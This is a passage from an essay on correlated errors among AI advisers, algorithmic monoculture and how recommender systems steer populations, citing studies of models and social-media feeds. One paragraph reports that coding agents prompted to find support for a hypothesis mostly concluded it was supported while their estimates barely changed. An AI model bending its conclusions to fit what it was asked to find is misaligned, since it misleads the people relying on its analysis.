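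That in turn depends on what people can still do unaided. Sharma and colleagues argue that losing a skill need not be disempowering, since few people with satellite navigation miss being able to steer by the stars. But people need the skill of judging advice in order to refuse it. *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (2026) found that users who felt more capable with AI kept using it despite its errors. People may therefore feel in charge even while they are losing the skill. According to *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (2026), studies of repeated use mostly measure whether people rely on AI appropriately, rather than whether they can still reason without it. One study it describes, by Riedl and Bogert, tracked chess players who used AI feedback, and found that some improved and others stagnated, depending on how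 they chose to engage with it.

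## What many advisers add when their errors are shared

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, worked out when a majority is more reliable than its members. Suppose a question has two answers, each adviser picks the right one with the same probability p, which is above one half, and the advisers err independently. By Condorcet's jury theorem, the majority's chance of being right then approaches certainty as the panel grows. In a panel of three with p = 0.7, all three are right with probability 0.7³ = 0.343, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441, so the majority is right 78.4 percent of the time. The majority in a panel of five is right 84 percent of the time, and in a panel of twenty-five, 98 percent. If p is below one half, the majority is less reliable than a single member.

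Shared errors limit how much accuracy extra advisers can add. Suppose that three times in ten, something about the question leads every adviser to the same answer, which is right 70 percent of the time, and that otherwise they answer independently. Each adviser is still as accurate as before, but the correlation between any two advisers' errors is now 0.3, on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. The majority of three is right 76 percent of the time, and no panel of any size can exceed 91 percent, because three times in ten the whole panel is no more accurate than one adviser. Agreement is also weaker evidence. When three independent advisers agree, they are right 93 percent of the time. With shared errors, this falls to 81 percent, because the chance that all three are wrong rises from 2.7 percent to 10.9 percent.

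### The effective number of advisers

Residents drawing up a city budget make estimates rather than yes-or-no choices, and for an average of estimates the loss has an exact formula. Let N advisers make errors that all have the same variance σ² (the average squared distance from the mean error), and let every pair of advisers have the same error correlation ρ. The sum of their errors has a variance made up of N terms of σ² and N(N − 1) terms of ρσ². Dividing by N² gives the variance of the average:

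σ²(1 + (N − 1)ρ)/N

An average of n fully independent advisers would have a variance of σ²/n. Setting the two equal and solving for n gives the effective number of advisers:

n = N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ)

As N grows, the equivalent number of independent advisers approaches an upper limit of 1/ρ. With ρ = 0.3, ten advisers are equivalent to 2.7 independent ones and a thousand to 3.3, so the last 990 add little more than half an independent adviser. Even ten thousand would cut the typical error only to 55 percent of a single adviser's, compared with 1 percent if their errors were independent.

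The formula holds for averages when the advisers' errors have equal variances and equal pairwise correlations. It is a rough guide for majority votes, or for panels that mix strong and weak members. It also leaves out any bias that is the same on every question. If all the advisers overstate the cost of roads by a tenth, their correlation does not change, but the city's average will also be a tenth too high.

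### How far current models err together

Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, measured the correlation for forecasts on 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting website Metaculus, all with outcomes known by the end of 2025. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro each gave a probability for every question, and Spiro subtracted the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no) to get each model's error. The models came from three different companies, but their errors had pairwise correlations of 0.74 to 0.82, with a mean of 0.77. The mean was 0.78 without the 154 questions whose answers were probably in the models' training data. By the formula, the three models are worth 1.18 independent ones. Spiro gives a figure of about 1.3, which is the ceiling for any number of models with this correlation. All three also overestimated the chance of a "yes" by 7 to 14 percentage points, so their average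 forecast is still 11 points too high.

A correlation of 0.77 overstates how far the models share faults. Well-informed forecasters all err in the same direction when an unlikely event happens, and two people who answered 50 percent to every question would have perfectly correlated errors. Spiro contrasted the models with human forecasters, whose errors typically correlated at 0.1 to 0.3 in earlier research, but did not measure individual people on these questions. Some of the shared error was still avoidable. The Metaculus crowd's average squared error was about half the best model's, although the crowd could follow the news while the questions were open.

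Other tasks give lower correlations that still leave few effective advisers. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence implied another, contradicted it or did neither. An answer counted as wrong if it differed from the majority view of 100 people. The mean correlation between models' errors was 0.39, so the nine models were worth 2.18 independent ones, and adding more similar models could not raise that above about 2.6. Their majority vote was right 72 percent of the time, no better than the best single model. Nine models with the same individual accuracy but independent errors would have reached about 94 percent. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. Many of the sentences were ambiguous, so some of these "errors" may reflect a reading that models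 share and most people don't.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested more recent models by having each choose the better of two answers to a prompt. On the same 400 pairs, the panels compared as follows.

| Panel in Hossain and colleagues | Models | Mean error correlation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5, Grok 4.5 | 3 | 0.56 | 1.41 |
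| Those three and three Gemini models | 6 | 0.44 | 1.88 |
| Small open-weight models | 5 | 0.20 | 2.77 |
| All of the above | 11 | 0.19 | 3.83 |

The strongest models made the fewest mistakes, but the three from different companies all made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as expected by chance. Errors correlated at 0.42 between leading models from different companies, at 0.40 between Gemini models, and at only 0.07 between a leading model and a small open one. In this test, mixing kinds of model reduced the correlation between errors far more than spreading ownership across several companies, which had almost no effect.

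A majority vote of the three top models was right 93.3 percent of the time, compared with 91.5 percent for a vote of all eleven, so someone who wants the best answer today would do better to ask only the three. The weaker models are more useful as protection against a fault that the leading ones share, but people have little reason to accept lower accuracy for that protection while nothing seems to be wrong.

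Fifty competing products would be equivalent to about 2.5 independent advisers at Kohli's correlation, and about 1.8 at the correlation between GPT, Claude and Grok. In either case, very little of the protection that independent errors offer would remain.

Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, dispute what such correlations mean. Two models that both pass easy questions and fail hard ones will look correlated even if they have nothing else in common. When the researchers allowed for the difficulty of each question, using results from 72 models on one test and 451 on another, most of the excess correlation disappeared and some of it turned negative. But they had to infer difficulty from the models' failures, so questions that all the models get wrong because of a shared weakness would just look hard. The OpenAI models showed no excess correlation on their own,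 and it emerged only as the researchers added other companies' models to the comparison.

One way around the problem is to measure difficulty by how people or weaker models respond to the items. Kohli grouped items by how much people disagreed about them, which explained only 7 percent of the gap between actual and independent voting, or 13.5 percent with finer groups. Hossain and colleagues used small models' failures, and the correlation between leading models hardly changed on one dataset and fell from 0.42 to 0.38 on another. Difficulty measured in these ways therefore does not account for most of the overlap in errors.

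If a question misleads every adviser, averaging their answers doesn't remove the shared error, whatever its cause. But the cause does affect the remedy and the comparison with central control. If advisers fail together because nobody has the necessary information, a central AI would fail as well, so dispersing the decision has not made the outcome worse. If they fail because developers trained them in similar ways, different training could help.

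### Whether the errors reach people

Correlated advice harms a collective decision only to the extent that people follow it. Suppose that the residents' own errors cancel out, and that each resident moves a fraction ε of the way towards an adviser. If the advisers' errors have correlation ρ, the error left in the city's average is about ε√ρ times a single adviser's typical error. With ε = 0.5 and ρ = 0.56, that is 0.5 × 0.75, or 37 percent, compared with less than 1 percent if the advisers were independent. In the correlated case, most of the reduction in error comes from residents keeping half of their own opinion, because averaging the advice removes only a quarter of its error.

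Spiro looked for this effect in real forecasts on 179 Metaculus questions that were open when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. For each question, Spiro compared the crowd's last forecast before that month with its first after January 2023. The crowd had moved in the direction of the models' forecasts (a correlation of 0.20), but it had also moved towards the actual outcome, which reading the news could explain. After Spiro adjusted for this, the crowd's movement towards the models was 2.3 percent of the way, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero (p = 0.36).

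That 2.3 percent is in effect an estimate of ε for a whole crowd, with a margin of error from −2.7 to 7.3 percent. The null result is weak evidence because the study had only a 23 percent chance of detecting an effect of the size it measured. Spiro estimates that a proper test would need about 500 questions. Metaculus users are also unusually skilled, and the second measurement was taken when few people regularly consulted chatbots. The result rules out heavy early reliance among expert forecasters, but it leaves open what happens among people who consult a more knowledgeable adviser every day.

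Spiro then compared the pattern of bias across five subjects, such as health and technology. The crowd's biases had a correlation of 0.87 with the models' biases before ChatGPT and −0.28 afterwards. Only 60 questions fell in the later period, and a permutation test found that a change this large could easily be chance (p = 0.92), so the drop doesn't show that people moved away from the models. The earlier resemblance, which was just short of statistical significance, suggests that models learned some of their biases from people. If so, a resident who asks a chatbot for a second opinion may get an error that was common before chatbots existed.

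AI advice can make people's errors less alike. In the cancer-diagnosis experiment of *Tool and Trainer* (2025), a score for shared errors was 47 without AI and 26 when participants had AI help during the task. People also share mistakes without AI. Simulated committees of unaided participants were right 70.5 percent of the time, but would have been right 75.6 percent of the time if their errors had been independent. An AI that corrects the most common mistakes can make the remaining ones more varied.

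### Consulting a panel

A careful resident might ask three advisers instead of one. In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) tested the effect of consulting more AI advisers with 348 Japanese crowdworkers. In the main experiment, participants predicted whether an American earned more than $50,000, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether someone at a speed-dating event wanted to meet a partner again. They made a first guess, saw predictions and short explanations from one, three or five AIs, then gave a final answer. Each AI was right in exactly 70 percent of cases, and the participants' first guesses were right in 64 percent.

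Three advisers were better than one on two of the three tasks. On the income task, for example, final accuracy rose from 70.6 to 73.7 percent. Five advisers brought no further gain on any task. When the five split three to two, participants' answers were no more accurate after the advice than before it.

Agreement among the advisers had a much larger effect than their number. On the income task, participants whose first guess was right kept it only 21 percent of the time when all three AIs wrongly disagreed with them, but 60 percent of the time when one AI dissented from the wrong majority. The other two tasks showed the same pattern. But dissent also made people less willing to accept good advice. Participants who began with a wrong answer switched to the right one 90 percent of the time when the panel was unanimous, but only 46 percent when it was split. Tsuchiya and Baba did not stage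 the disagreements, so the split cases may also have differed from the unanimous ones in other ways. Their advisers were decision trees, simple prediction rules trained on the same 500 cases, with explanations written by GPT-4o, so the percentages may not apply to chatbots.

In the worked example at the start of this section, a correlation of 0.3 made unanimous error four times as common among three advisers. People are least likely to stand by their own correct answer when all the advisers agree on a wrong one. Shared errors therefore weaken both the averaging and the individual's freedom to ignore advice, which was supposed to catch what averaging missed.

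Truly independent advisers would look less reassuring, because they would often disagree even when their majority was right. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, calculated how often a user would see a split, meaning at least two advisers on each side. With twenty independent advisers who are each right 90 percent of the time, the majority is right in more than 99.999 percent of cases, but the user sees a split in 61 percent of cases. As a panel grows, both a correct majority and a visible split become nearly certain, at rates that depend on the advisers' accuracy. Below 80 percent accuracy, a large enough panel is split more often than its majority is right.

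A split vote is still informative. With fourteen independent advisers who are each right 70 percent of the time, the majority is right in 93.8 percent of cases overall and in 84.5 percent of those that divide eight to six. It is therefore reasonable for a user to trust the advice less after a close vote, but not to discard it because the experts disagree. Panels of current models may show users fewer splits because the models share errors. In simulations by Sasahara and colleagues, correlated panels split less often than independent ones, so a product could look dependable because its components make the same mistakes.

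### One system made of many

Researchers call it algorithmic monoculture when every decision of a certain kind relies on the same algorithm, as when competing landlords set rents with the same pricing software. The name comes from farming, where one disease can destroy a crop with no variety. A 2021 model by Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan shows how monoculture can arise without anyone wanting it. Two firms each choose between a private hiring algorithm and a slightly more accurate one that both can use. Each firm does better with the shared algorithm whatever the other chooses, but their hires can be worse on average than if each had used its private one.

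Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, nevertheless think critics have exaggerated the danger. One of their three replies to the argument from the wisdom of crowds is that the models behind it assume independent errors, which neither algorithms nor people have. Hiring managers, for instance, commonly overrate attractive candidates and underrate those with foreign accents, so replacing a shared algorithm with many human judges also produces correlated mistakes.

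They also argue that incentives limit how bad a monoculture can get before a firm leaves it, since a firm whose rivals all use the same algorithm can profit by finding good candidates that the algorithm overlooks. In a model they draw on, total welfare under free choice is at least half of the best possible. This argument is weaker for the city budget, because a firm that finds a better candidate keeps the benefit, while a resident who pays for an unusual adviser barely moves the average and gains almost nothing.

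Hedden and Raghavan's remaining reply, which bears most directly on the comparison with central control, is that a single system can contain many algorithms and average their scores. They simulated a labour market with 1,000 candidates in which firms shared one noisy estimate of each candidate, made independent estimates, or shared the average of all those independent estimates. Firms that shared the average chose the best candidates, firms that made independent estimates came close behind, and firms that shared one noisy estimate came last. The independent firms together had as much information as the pooled system, but each decision used only one firm's part of it.

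The first city could therefore run fifty different models and average their budgets. It would get whatever independence those models offer, and it could check their past errors and drop duplicates, which ten thousand residents choosing apps separately cannot easily do. Independent errors are thus a reason to use many models, but not in themselves a reason to have many owners or deciders. Someone could still capture the city's aggregation rule by controlling the weight it gives each model. Hedden and Raghavan add that combining every source in one system may cost too much to be practical.

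Hedden and Raghavan concede more on exploration. Suppose a town has two restaurants, and each diner goes to the one with the better record so far. If the better restaurant has a run of bad evenings at the start, everyone who shares that record may avoid it for good. Groups that keep separate records are less likely to all make this mistake. Hedden and Raghavan prove a version of this for a long enough series of choices, showing that several groups that do not share information identify the better option more often than a single group that does. A shared system can supply the missing exploration if a few people like to take risks, or if a platform deliberately tries out uncertain options.

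*Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science* (Fazelpour, O'Brien and Rubin, 2026) reports a similar pattern in simulated research communities, where teams searched for good combinations of research choices, some of which an AI could recommend. When the AI recommended the same solution to everyone, the community gained only if the problem split neatly into parts and the teams consulted the AI in moderation. Otherwise the teams settled too early on similar strategies. Having the AI choose at random among several good recommendations helped only with problems that split neatly, while fitting the recommendation to each team's other choices helped with a much wider range of problems. A single supplier can leave its users more or less diverse, depending on how it designs its advice.

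There is also evidence against the fear that AI analysts would all choose the same method. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) asked two coding agents to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policy, a task 73 human teams had already done with the same data. Twenty runs of Codex produced about as many different analyses as twenty human teams. Twenty runs of Claude Code produced 1,058, nearly three times as many. The agents' estimates were mostly close to the human ones.

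Varied methods did not protect the conclusions, though. When prompted to look for results that supported the hypothesis, 90 percent of Claude Code runs concluded that it was supported, up from 10 percent, while the estimates barely changed. Twenty analysts who choose their methods separately are not independent if the same person instructs all of them. Variety of method also doesn't establish that errors are independent, because nobody knows the true answer to the immigration question.

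### People and models that err differently

The best evidence for mixing people with machines comes from medicine. In *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025) took 40,762 physician diagnoses of 2,133 written cases with known solutions and gave the same case descriptions to five language models. They then combined the ranked lists of diagnoses, giving more weight to diagnoses near the top of a list and to sources that had done well on other cases. Groups that mixed physicians and models outperformed both physicians alone and models alone.

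Adding one physician to the five models improved the results, even though the models together had already beaten 85 percent of the physicians. The physician helped because people and models made different errors. Depending on the model, the correct diagnosis was missing from its list in 34 to 54 percent of cases, and in 30 to 38 percent of those an individual physician had named it. Models agreed with one another more than with physicians, and the difference was greatest when they were wrong. Wrong answers from people and models were therefore spread over many diseases, while right answers all named the same one.

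The models in this study, among them GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, are now several generations old. Physicians added least to the best of them, which suggests that the benefit may shrink as models improve. The cases were written descriptions that editors had chosen partly for their teaching value, and Zöller and colleagues regard the measured gains as an upper limit on what a clinic could expect. But whatever the models' age, a person who is usually worse than the machine can still improve the result if they are right often enough where it is wrong.

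### What diversity requires

Advisers are worth counting separately only if they are different models. Fifty apps built on one model are a single adviser, apart from any variation due to their instructions and settings. The results of Hossain and colleagues suggest that using different brands is not enough either. A city that wanted independent advice would have to measure advisers' errors on past questions with known answers, calculate how correlated those errors are, and prefer an adviser that increases the effective number of advisers over one that merely scores well. It would need to repeat these tests as suppliers updated their products.

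Different models can still fail together if they learned from the same data. In *Monoculture Robust Learning*, Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026) separate errors caused by randomness in training from errors caused by the data. Fresh training runs on the same data can reduce only the first kind. Suppose that one person in a hundred belongs to a group with unusual needs, and that all the developers train on the same 100 records. The chance that those records include nobody from the group is 0.99 to the power of 100, or 37 percent. If that happens, none of the models has any evidence about what the group needs, however many are trained. With 300 independent records, the chance falls to 5 percent. For the city, an adviser trained on one neighbourhood's repair requests may therefore be more useful than another general model with a better average score, because it learned from information that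 the others lack.

The remaining requirement is that people judge the case before they see the advice, because a resident who sees it first can no longer supply an independent opinion. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) compared the usual arrangement, where a person sees the AI's recommendation and then decides, with one where a person and an AI judge the case separately. If the two agree, their answer stands, and if they disagree, a second person who has not seen the advice breaks the tie. Across ten datasets with more than 41,000 human decisions, on subjects from skin cancer to faked videos, separate judgement was more accurate in every dataset, by 4.45 percentage points overall. The comparison somewhat favours separate judgement, because between 22 and 49 percent of cases needed a second person.

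The gain came from cases in which the AI was right. People who disagreed with correct advice adopted it only 34 percent of the time, whereas the tie-breaker independently reached the AI's answer 71 percent of the time. The result reversed when the AI was wrong. People who had seen bad advice kept their own correct answer 80 percent of the time, but the tie-breaker sided against the AI only 47 percent of the time. Overall accuracy in such cases was about 12 points lower than with ordinary advice. The gains outweighed the losses because the AIs in these datasets were right 77 percent of the time.

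That trade is less attractive to someone whose main worry is an AI that has gone wrong. With two possible answers, the procedure amounts to a majority vote among two people and the AI. The AI can never outvote two people who agree, but it decides every case where they would disagree, so it has more formal power than an adviser that only makes suggestions. A city could keep the independent judgements without giving the AI a vote if residents recorded a budget before seeing the AI's advice and could revise it afterwards.

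Those first budgets would also make steering easier to measure, because they show directly what residents would have done without the suggestions, at least for residents whose opinions earlier advice has not shaped.

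## How recommender systems steer a population

Suppose a million people each choose between two options and are equally likely to pick either. On average 500,000 pick the first, and the typical chance variation in that total is √(1,000,000 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 500. Now suppose a recommender system, the software that decides which posts, videos or products people see first, makes everyone 2 percentage points more likely to pick the first option. The expected total rises by 20,000, which is 40 times the chance variation. If a separate coin toss instead decided which option each person was nudged toward, the nudges would mostly cancel, typically shifting the total by about 0.02 × √1,000,000 = 20 choices.

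People could hardly detect a nudge of this size in their own behaviour. Someone who used to pick the first option exactly half the time would have to make about 2,500 such choices before a 2-point change was twice as large as the chance variation in their record. If the system always recommends the first option, the total moves by 20,000 even if people follow the advice only 4 percent of the time and ignore it otherwise, since 0.04 × (100 − 50) = 2 percentage points.

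Real markets lie between one system and a million separate ones. If k companies have equal shares of the population and each picks a direction independently, the typical net shift is 20,000/√k. That is about 6,300 choices for ten companies and 2,000 for a hundred, and it would take 1,600 companies to bring the shift down to the chance variation of 500. If the companies share leanings, so that their nudges have a correlation of ρ, the typical shift stays above 20,000√ρ however many companies there are. Dispersed ownership still reduces what any single owner can do, because someone who corrupts one company out of ten moves 2,000 choices instead of 20,000.

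### From one ranking to the next

Each nudge in this example happens once, but a recommender system's nudges can build on one another, because the company uses people's responses to decide what to show them next. The system predicts which items a person will engage with and puts those near the top. People click mostly on what they see there and start to follow some of the accounts they come across. The company then trains the system on those clicks and follows. In April 2023, Twitter's system predicted ten kinds of engagement, including replying to a tweet and lingering on it for at least two minutes (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025, *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*).

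Position alone has a large effect on clicks. In *An engine not a camera*, Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024) measured this effect for search engines with a browser extension that randomly rearranged results while more than 80 people searched as usual. Over five months and about 57,000 queries, moving Google's top result down one place cut its clicks by 42 percent. Suppose two pages are equally useful, but whichever comes first gets 100 clicks and the other gets 58. A system that treated clicks as a measure of quality would rate the first page much higher and keep it on top, where it would keep getting more clicks than the other.

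Engineers can correct click data for an item's position in the list. This correction doesn't help if a recommendation has changed what someone likes or whom they follow, because the new clicks then reflect a real preference that the system helped to create. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work suggesting that training on such data can make users behave more alike. That would raise the correlation between nudges even if nobody intended it. The loop can also weaken. In a study the paper describes, automated accounts switched from extreme to moderate videos, and YouTube's recommendations quickly stopped reflecting the extreme viewing.

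### Measuring the power to steer

Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, proposed a measure of how far a company could change people's behaviour by changing its algorithm. Let z(u) describe what person u does now, and z_f(u) what the same person would do if the company switched to an alternative algorithm f. For N people, performative power is

P = sup over f of (1/N) Σ E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))]

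Here "dist" is the distance between the two behaviours, E is the average over chance, and "sup" is the largest effect any alternative could have (strictly, the least upper bound). If the most effective change available to a video platform would add three minutes a day to every viewer's time on radical content, the platform's performative power over that outcome is three minutes a day.

Steering is the change a system actually causes, whereas performative power is the most it could cause. Unlike steering, performative power also ignores the direction of changes. It averages their sizes across individuals, so nudging a million people by 2 points each counts as 2 points whether the nudges all go the same way or in random directions. A company could therefore have considerable power over individuals while barely moving the population's total, for example if its system polarizes people by pushing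 half of them one way and half the other.

Since P refers to the most effective action, the measured effect of any one action gives a minimum for P. Hardt and colleagues took their minimum from a 2015 study of search advertising. Showing an advertisement in the first position rather than the second produced 0.0048 more clicks per display, an increase of 21 percent on the second position's average. The 42 percent from Google is a later, larger minimum and applies to ordinary results rather than advertisements. When Mendler-Dünner and colleagues moved the top result down and also showed advertisements or shopping boxes, it lost 66 percent of its clicks. They had in mind the European Commission's 2017 decision to fine Google's parent company €2.42 billion for favouring its own shopping service in search results. *Performative Prediction* (2023), a survey of the wider field, presents the measure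 as attractive for such cases because investigators can apply it to any outcome without first modelling how the market works.

Hardt and colleagues also use the measure to separate learning from steering. A company can make better predictions by learning what people will do, or by steering them towards behaviour that is easier to predict, for instance by rewarding video makers who always produce the same kind of video. They prove that the company's gain from taking its own influence into account is at most 4LP, where L measures how sensitive its prediction error is to changes in people's behaviour. If P is close to zero, the company gains little from steering beyond what it could get by learning alone.

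All these measurements are of clicks. It is harder to tell whether a ranking can also change what people believe, and experiments on this seem at first to contradict one another.

### Seven weeks on X

The clearest evidence that recommender systems can steer a population comes from X, formerly Twitter, where users in 2023 could choose between two feeds. The chronological feed showed posts from the accounts a user followed, newest first. The default algorithmic feed added posts from other accounts and ordered everything by the company's formula. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned active American users to one of the feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. X had no part in the study. Of the 4,965 people who completed it, about 1,200 had previously used the chronological feed and about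 3,760 the algorithmic one, so the researchers could measure the effects of switching the algorithm on and of switching it off.

| Outcome in Gauthier and colleagues | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Shares Republican policy priorities | +4.7 points | +0.9 |
| Finds the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Anti-Zelensky sentiment | +7.4 | −0.8 |
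| Follows at least one conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

Each figure compares people who switched with people who had started on the same feed and stayed there. The effects of switching the algorithm on are all statistically significant, and those of switching it off are not. The margins of error are wide, so the true shifts in the three attitudes could be as small as 1 point or as large as 13. The questions on these attitudes were also selected from a larger set, but an index of all the questions on policy and current events moved in the same direction, by 0.12 standard deviations (p = 0.004). Republicans and independents seem to account for the change. Democrats' views hardly moved, but the sample was too small to test this difference reliably. Switching the algorithm on or off had no detectable effect on which party people supported or on affective polarization (dislike of the other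 party).

To find out why, the researchers recorded the first 100 posts that several hundred participants would see in each feed. Conservative posts were 20 percent more common in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one, and liberal posts were 3 percent more common. Posts by political activists were 27 percent more common, and posts by news organizations were 58 percent less common. People who switched to the algorithmic feed began to follow more conservative activists, whose posts then appeared in their chronological feeds too. After seven weeks, posts from conservative accounts were 60 percent more common in the chronological feeds of these people than in those of people who had stayed on the chronological feed throughout.

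This helps to explain why switching the algorithm off did so little. People no longer saw posts in the order X chose, but they still followed the accounts that the algorithm had introduced them to. Although nobody chooses the order of a chronological feed, a long-standing user's feed can still reflect years of recommendations. Switching the algorithm off therefore does not show what people would have done without those recommendations.

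Gauthier and colleagues accept that part of the asymmetry could also come from differences between the people who used each feed before the study. The researchers randomized only the feed people used during the study. Those who had previously chosen the chronological feed were older and better educated on average, and used X more for news. Adjusting for such differences did not change the results, but people who choose to avoid an algorithm may also react to it differently. If so, the shifts of 5 to 7 points may not apply to the three-quarters of users who had stayed with the default.

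### Why other experiments found less

The best-known experiments before the X study took place during the 2020 American election, when academics working with Meta moved consenting Facebook and Instagram users from the default feed to a chronological one. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, detected no change in users' polarization or political attitudes. But they found that users saw more political and more untrustworthy content on both platforms, saw less uncivil content on Facebook, and spent much less time on either.

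The Meta experiment is comparable to the half of the X study in which people switched the algorithm off, and that half also found no effect. The Meta result therefore does not contradict the effect of switching an algorithm on. It shows that restoring a chronological feed is unlikely to undo, within a few weeks, any political effects the algorithm may have had.

The same explanation works less well for another experiment from the 2020 election. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* reports that researchers reduced what 23,377 users saw from politically like-minded sources by about a third. This changed the content directly, whatever accounts people followed, but had no measurable effect on any of eight attitudes. One likely reason is that political information and news were only a small fraction of what people saw from those sources on Facebook, which left a change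 in ranking little chance to affect political opinions. On X, about half the posts in both feeds were political.

Liu and colleagues ran four experiments with 8,883 people on a site they built to resemble YouTube. In three of them, participants watched a first video about gun control or the minimum wage and then chose what to watch next from four recommendations. Some people were shown three recommendations that took the same side as the video they had just seen, while others were shown two from each side. In the fourth experiment, participants watched a fixed sequence of videos that either grew more extreme or did not.

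The recommendations changed what people watched and for how long, but did not substantially change their attitudes. Participants spent an average of 23 minutes on the videos, according to the University of Pennsylvania, whereas the X experiment lasted seven weeks. Gun control and the minimum wage are also old disputes, and many people have settled views on them. Liu and colleagues say their results do not rule out effects from longer exposure or on small groups of susceptible people. They also cite an experiment with more than 2,000 frequent YouTube users in which nudges led people to watch more balanced news, again without detectable effects on attitudes.

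The remaining experiment changed people's exposure to posts that expressed hostility to the other party or support for undemocratic practices. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, recruited 1,256 X users in the summer of 2024. A browser extension intercepted each person's algorithmic feed, used a language model to score the political posts, and reordered them before they appeared. The extension made no changes for the first three days. For the next week, it moved hostile or antidemocratic posts down for one group and added more of them for another, while control groups kept their usual feeds.

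People who saw fewer hostile posts ended up 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party on a scale of 0 to 100, and those who saw more ended up 2.5 degrees cooler. Each result is only just statistically significant (p = 0.035 and 0.036), but they point in opposite directions, as the researchers had predicted. In short surveys inside the feed, the effects were 3.2 and 2.6 degrees. Northeastern Global News gives the effects in the study *Science* published in 2025 as about 2 degrees each way. Piccardi and colleagues estimate that an effect of this size equals about three years of change in American polarization. They measured the effect the day after the experiment ended, so it may not have lasted. People's anger and sadness had clearly changed while they were scrolling, but those effects had disappeared by then.

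A week of re-ranking changed feelings towards the other party and seven weeks of X's own algorithm did not, perhaps because the two changes were very different. The extension cut people's exposure to hostile political posts by 91 percent, whereas switching between X's two feeds altered many things at once, including the amount of entertainment. Gauthier and colleagues also suggest that party loyalties change slowly, while opinions about a war or a criminal investigation are easier to move. The results fit together if ranking matters most when it changes a large part of someone's political reading, over weeks rather than minutes, and on questions they have not already settled. That would also fit the small effect of the covert chatbot, which rarely had a chance to discuss its subject.

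Each of these experiments changed what a small share of users saw, while everyone else went on posting as before. If X promoted activists to all its users, people who post would see what succeeds and might write more of it. Hardt and colleagues' method of calculating a minimum from experiments on position also assumes that what one viewer sees does not affect what others consume. The effect on a whole population could therefore be larger than the sum of the measured individual effects, or smaller if people came to distrust the feed.

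### Whether more rankers would help

The obvious way to disperse this power is to let people choose who ranks the posts they see. Bluesky, a social network similar to X, already lets users subscribe to feeds designed by outsiders. This disperses the aggregation rule while keeping users on one network. To test its effect directly, researchers could randomly give some new users one default feed and others a choice among many, then compare how far opinions within each group moved together.

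X offered a limited version of this choice, and 76 percent of the participants had stayed with the default. If the people in the opening example did the same, most of the benefit would go to the minority who switched feeds, and a 2-point nudge from the default feed would still move 15,200 choices in a million.

The extension built by Piccardi and colleagues shows that outsiders can re-rank a feed without the platform's help. It worked only in a desktop browser and added about three seconds when a user first opened the feed. It couldn't access all of X's posts, so it could only reorder those X had already selected or insert posts from other participants' feeds. The extension changed how participants felt about other people, but 74 percent of them noticed no effect on their experience. An outside ranker that became popular would gain the same kind of power as the platform it was meant to check.

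Milli and colleagues asked 806 Twitter users in February 2023 about the first ten tweets in their algorithmic and chronological feeds. The algorithm selected more tweets that expressed anger and hostility to the other political side, and people said these tweets made them feel worse about their political opponents. Users did not prefer the political tweets it chose. The researchers then assembled a third feed from the tweets each person said they most wanted to see. It contained less anger and hostility, but it may also have contained more tweets that agreed with the user's own views. Ranking by stated preference would thus replace a push that many users share with smaller pushes towards what each user already believes. These would partly cancel out across the population, but they could also move people further apart. Nobody in the study used the third feed, so its effect on opinions is unknown.

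In one of Hardt and colleagues' models, two competing companies that offer perfect substitutes have no performative power, because users leave as soon as either asks more of them than the other. Rival social networks are poor substitutes, since someone who leaves loses their contacts. Rival rankers on the same network are closer substitutes, because a user can change feeds and keep the same contacts.

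In a second model, many companies have equal shares of the users and the same goal. As the number of companies grows, each one's power shrinks towards zero, so none gains anything by trying to steer users. But if they all arrive at the same predictor, people encounter it wherever they go and end up behaving just as they would if a monopolist had used it. Competition removes only each company's ability to choose that outcome. If the companies collude, perhaps because the same investors own them, their combined power equals a monopolist's.

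A whole population could drift in one direction without anyone being able to move it, which is a serious problem for the premise that nobody can move everyone at once. A shared goal, such as maximizing engagement, might be enough to cause this. The evidence on whether engagement requires hostility is mixed. Twitter's engagement-based ranking favoured hostile tweets, but when Piccardi and colleagues moved such posts down, they found no significant change in time spent, reposts or likes. In their data, hostile political posts got no more engagement than moderate ones. Competing rankers may therefore be able to avoid a drift towards hostility without losing users.

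### Influence among the users

Using many recommender systems instead of a few would not necessarily spread influence more evenly, because a few popular users might dominate whichever feeds people chose. In *Can We Fix Social Media?*, Larooij and Törnberg (2025) simulated a network of 500 users. A language model controlled each user's posts, reposts and follows, using a profile based on American survey data. After 10,000 steps, the top tenth of users had 75 to 80 percent of all followers, and users overwhelmingly followed others from their own party. Users with more partisan profiles had slightly more followers.

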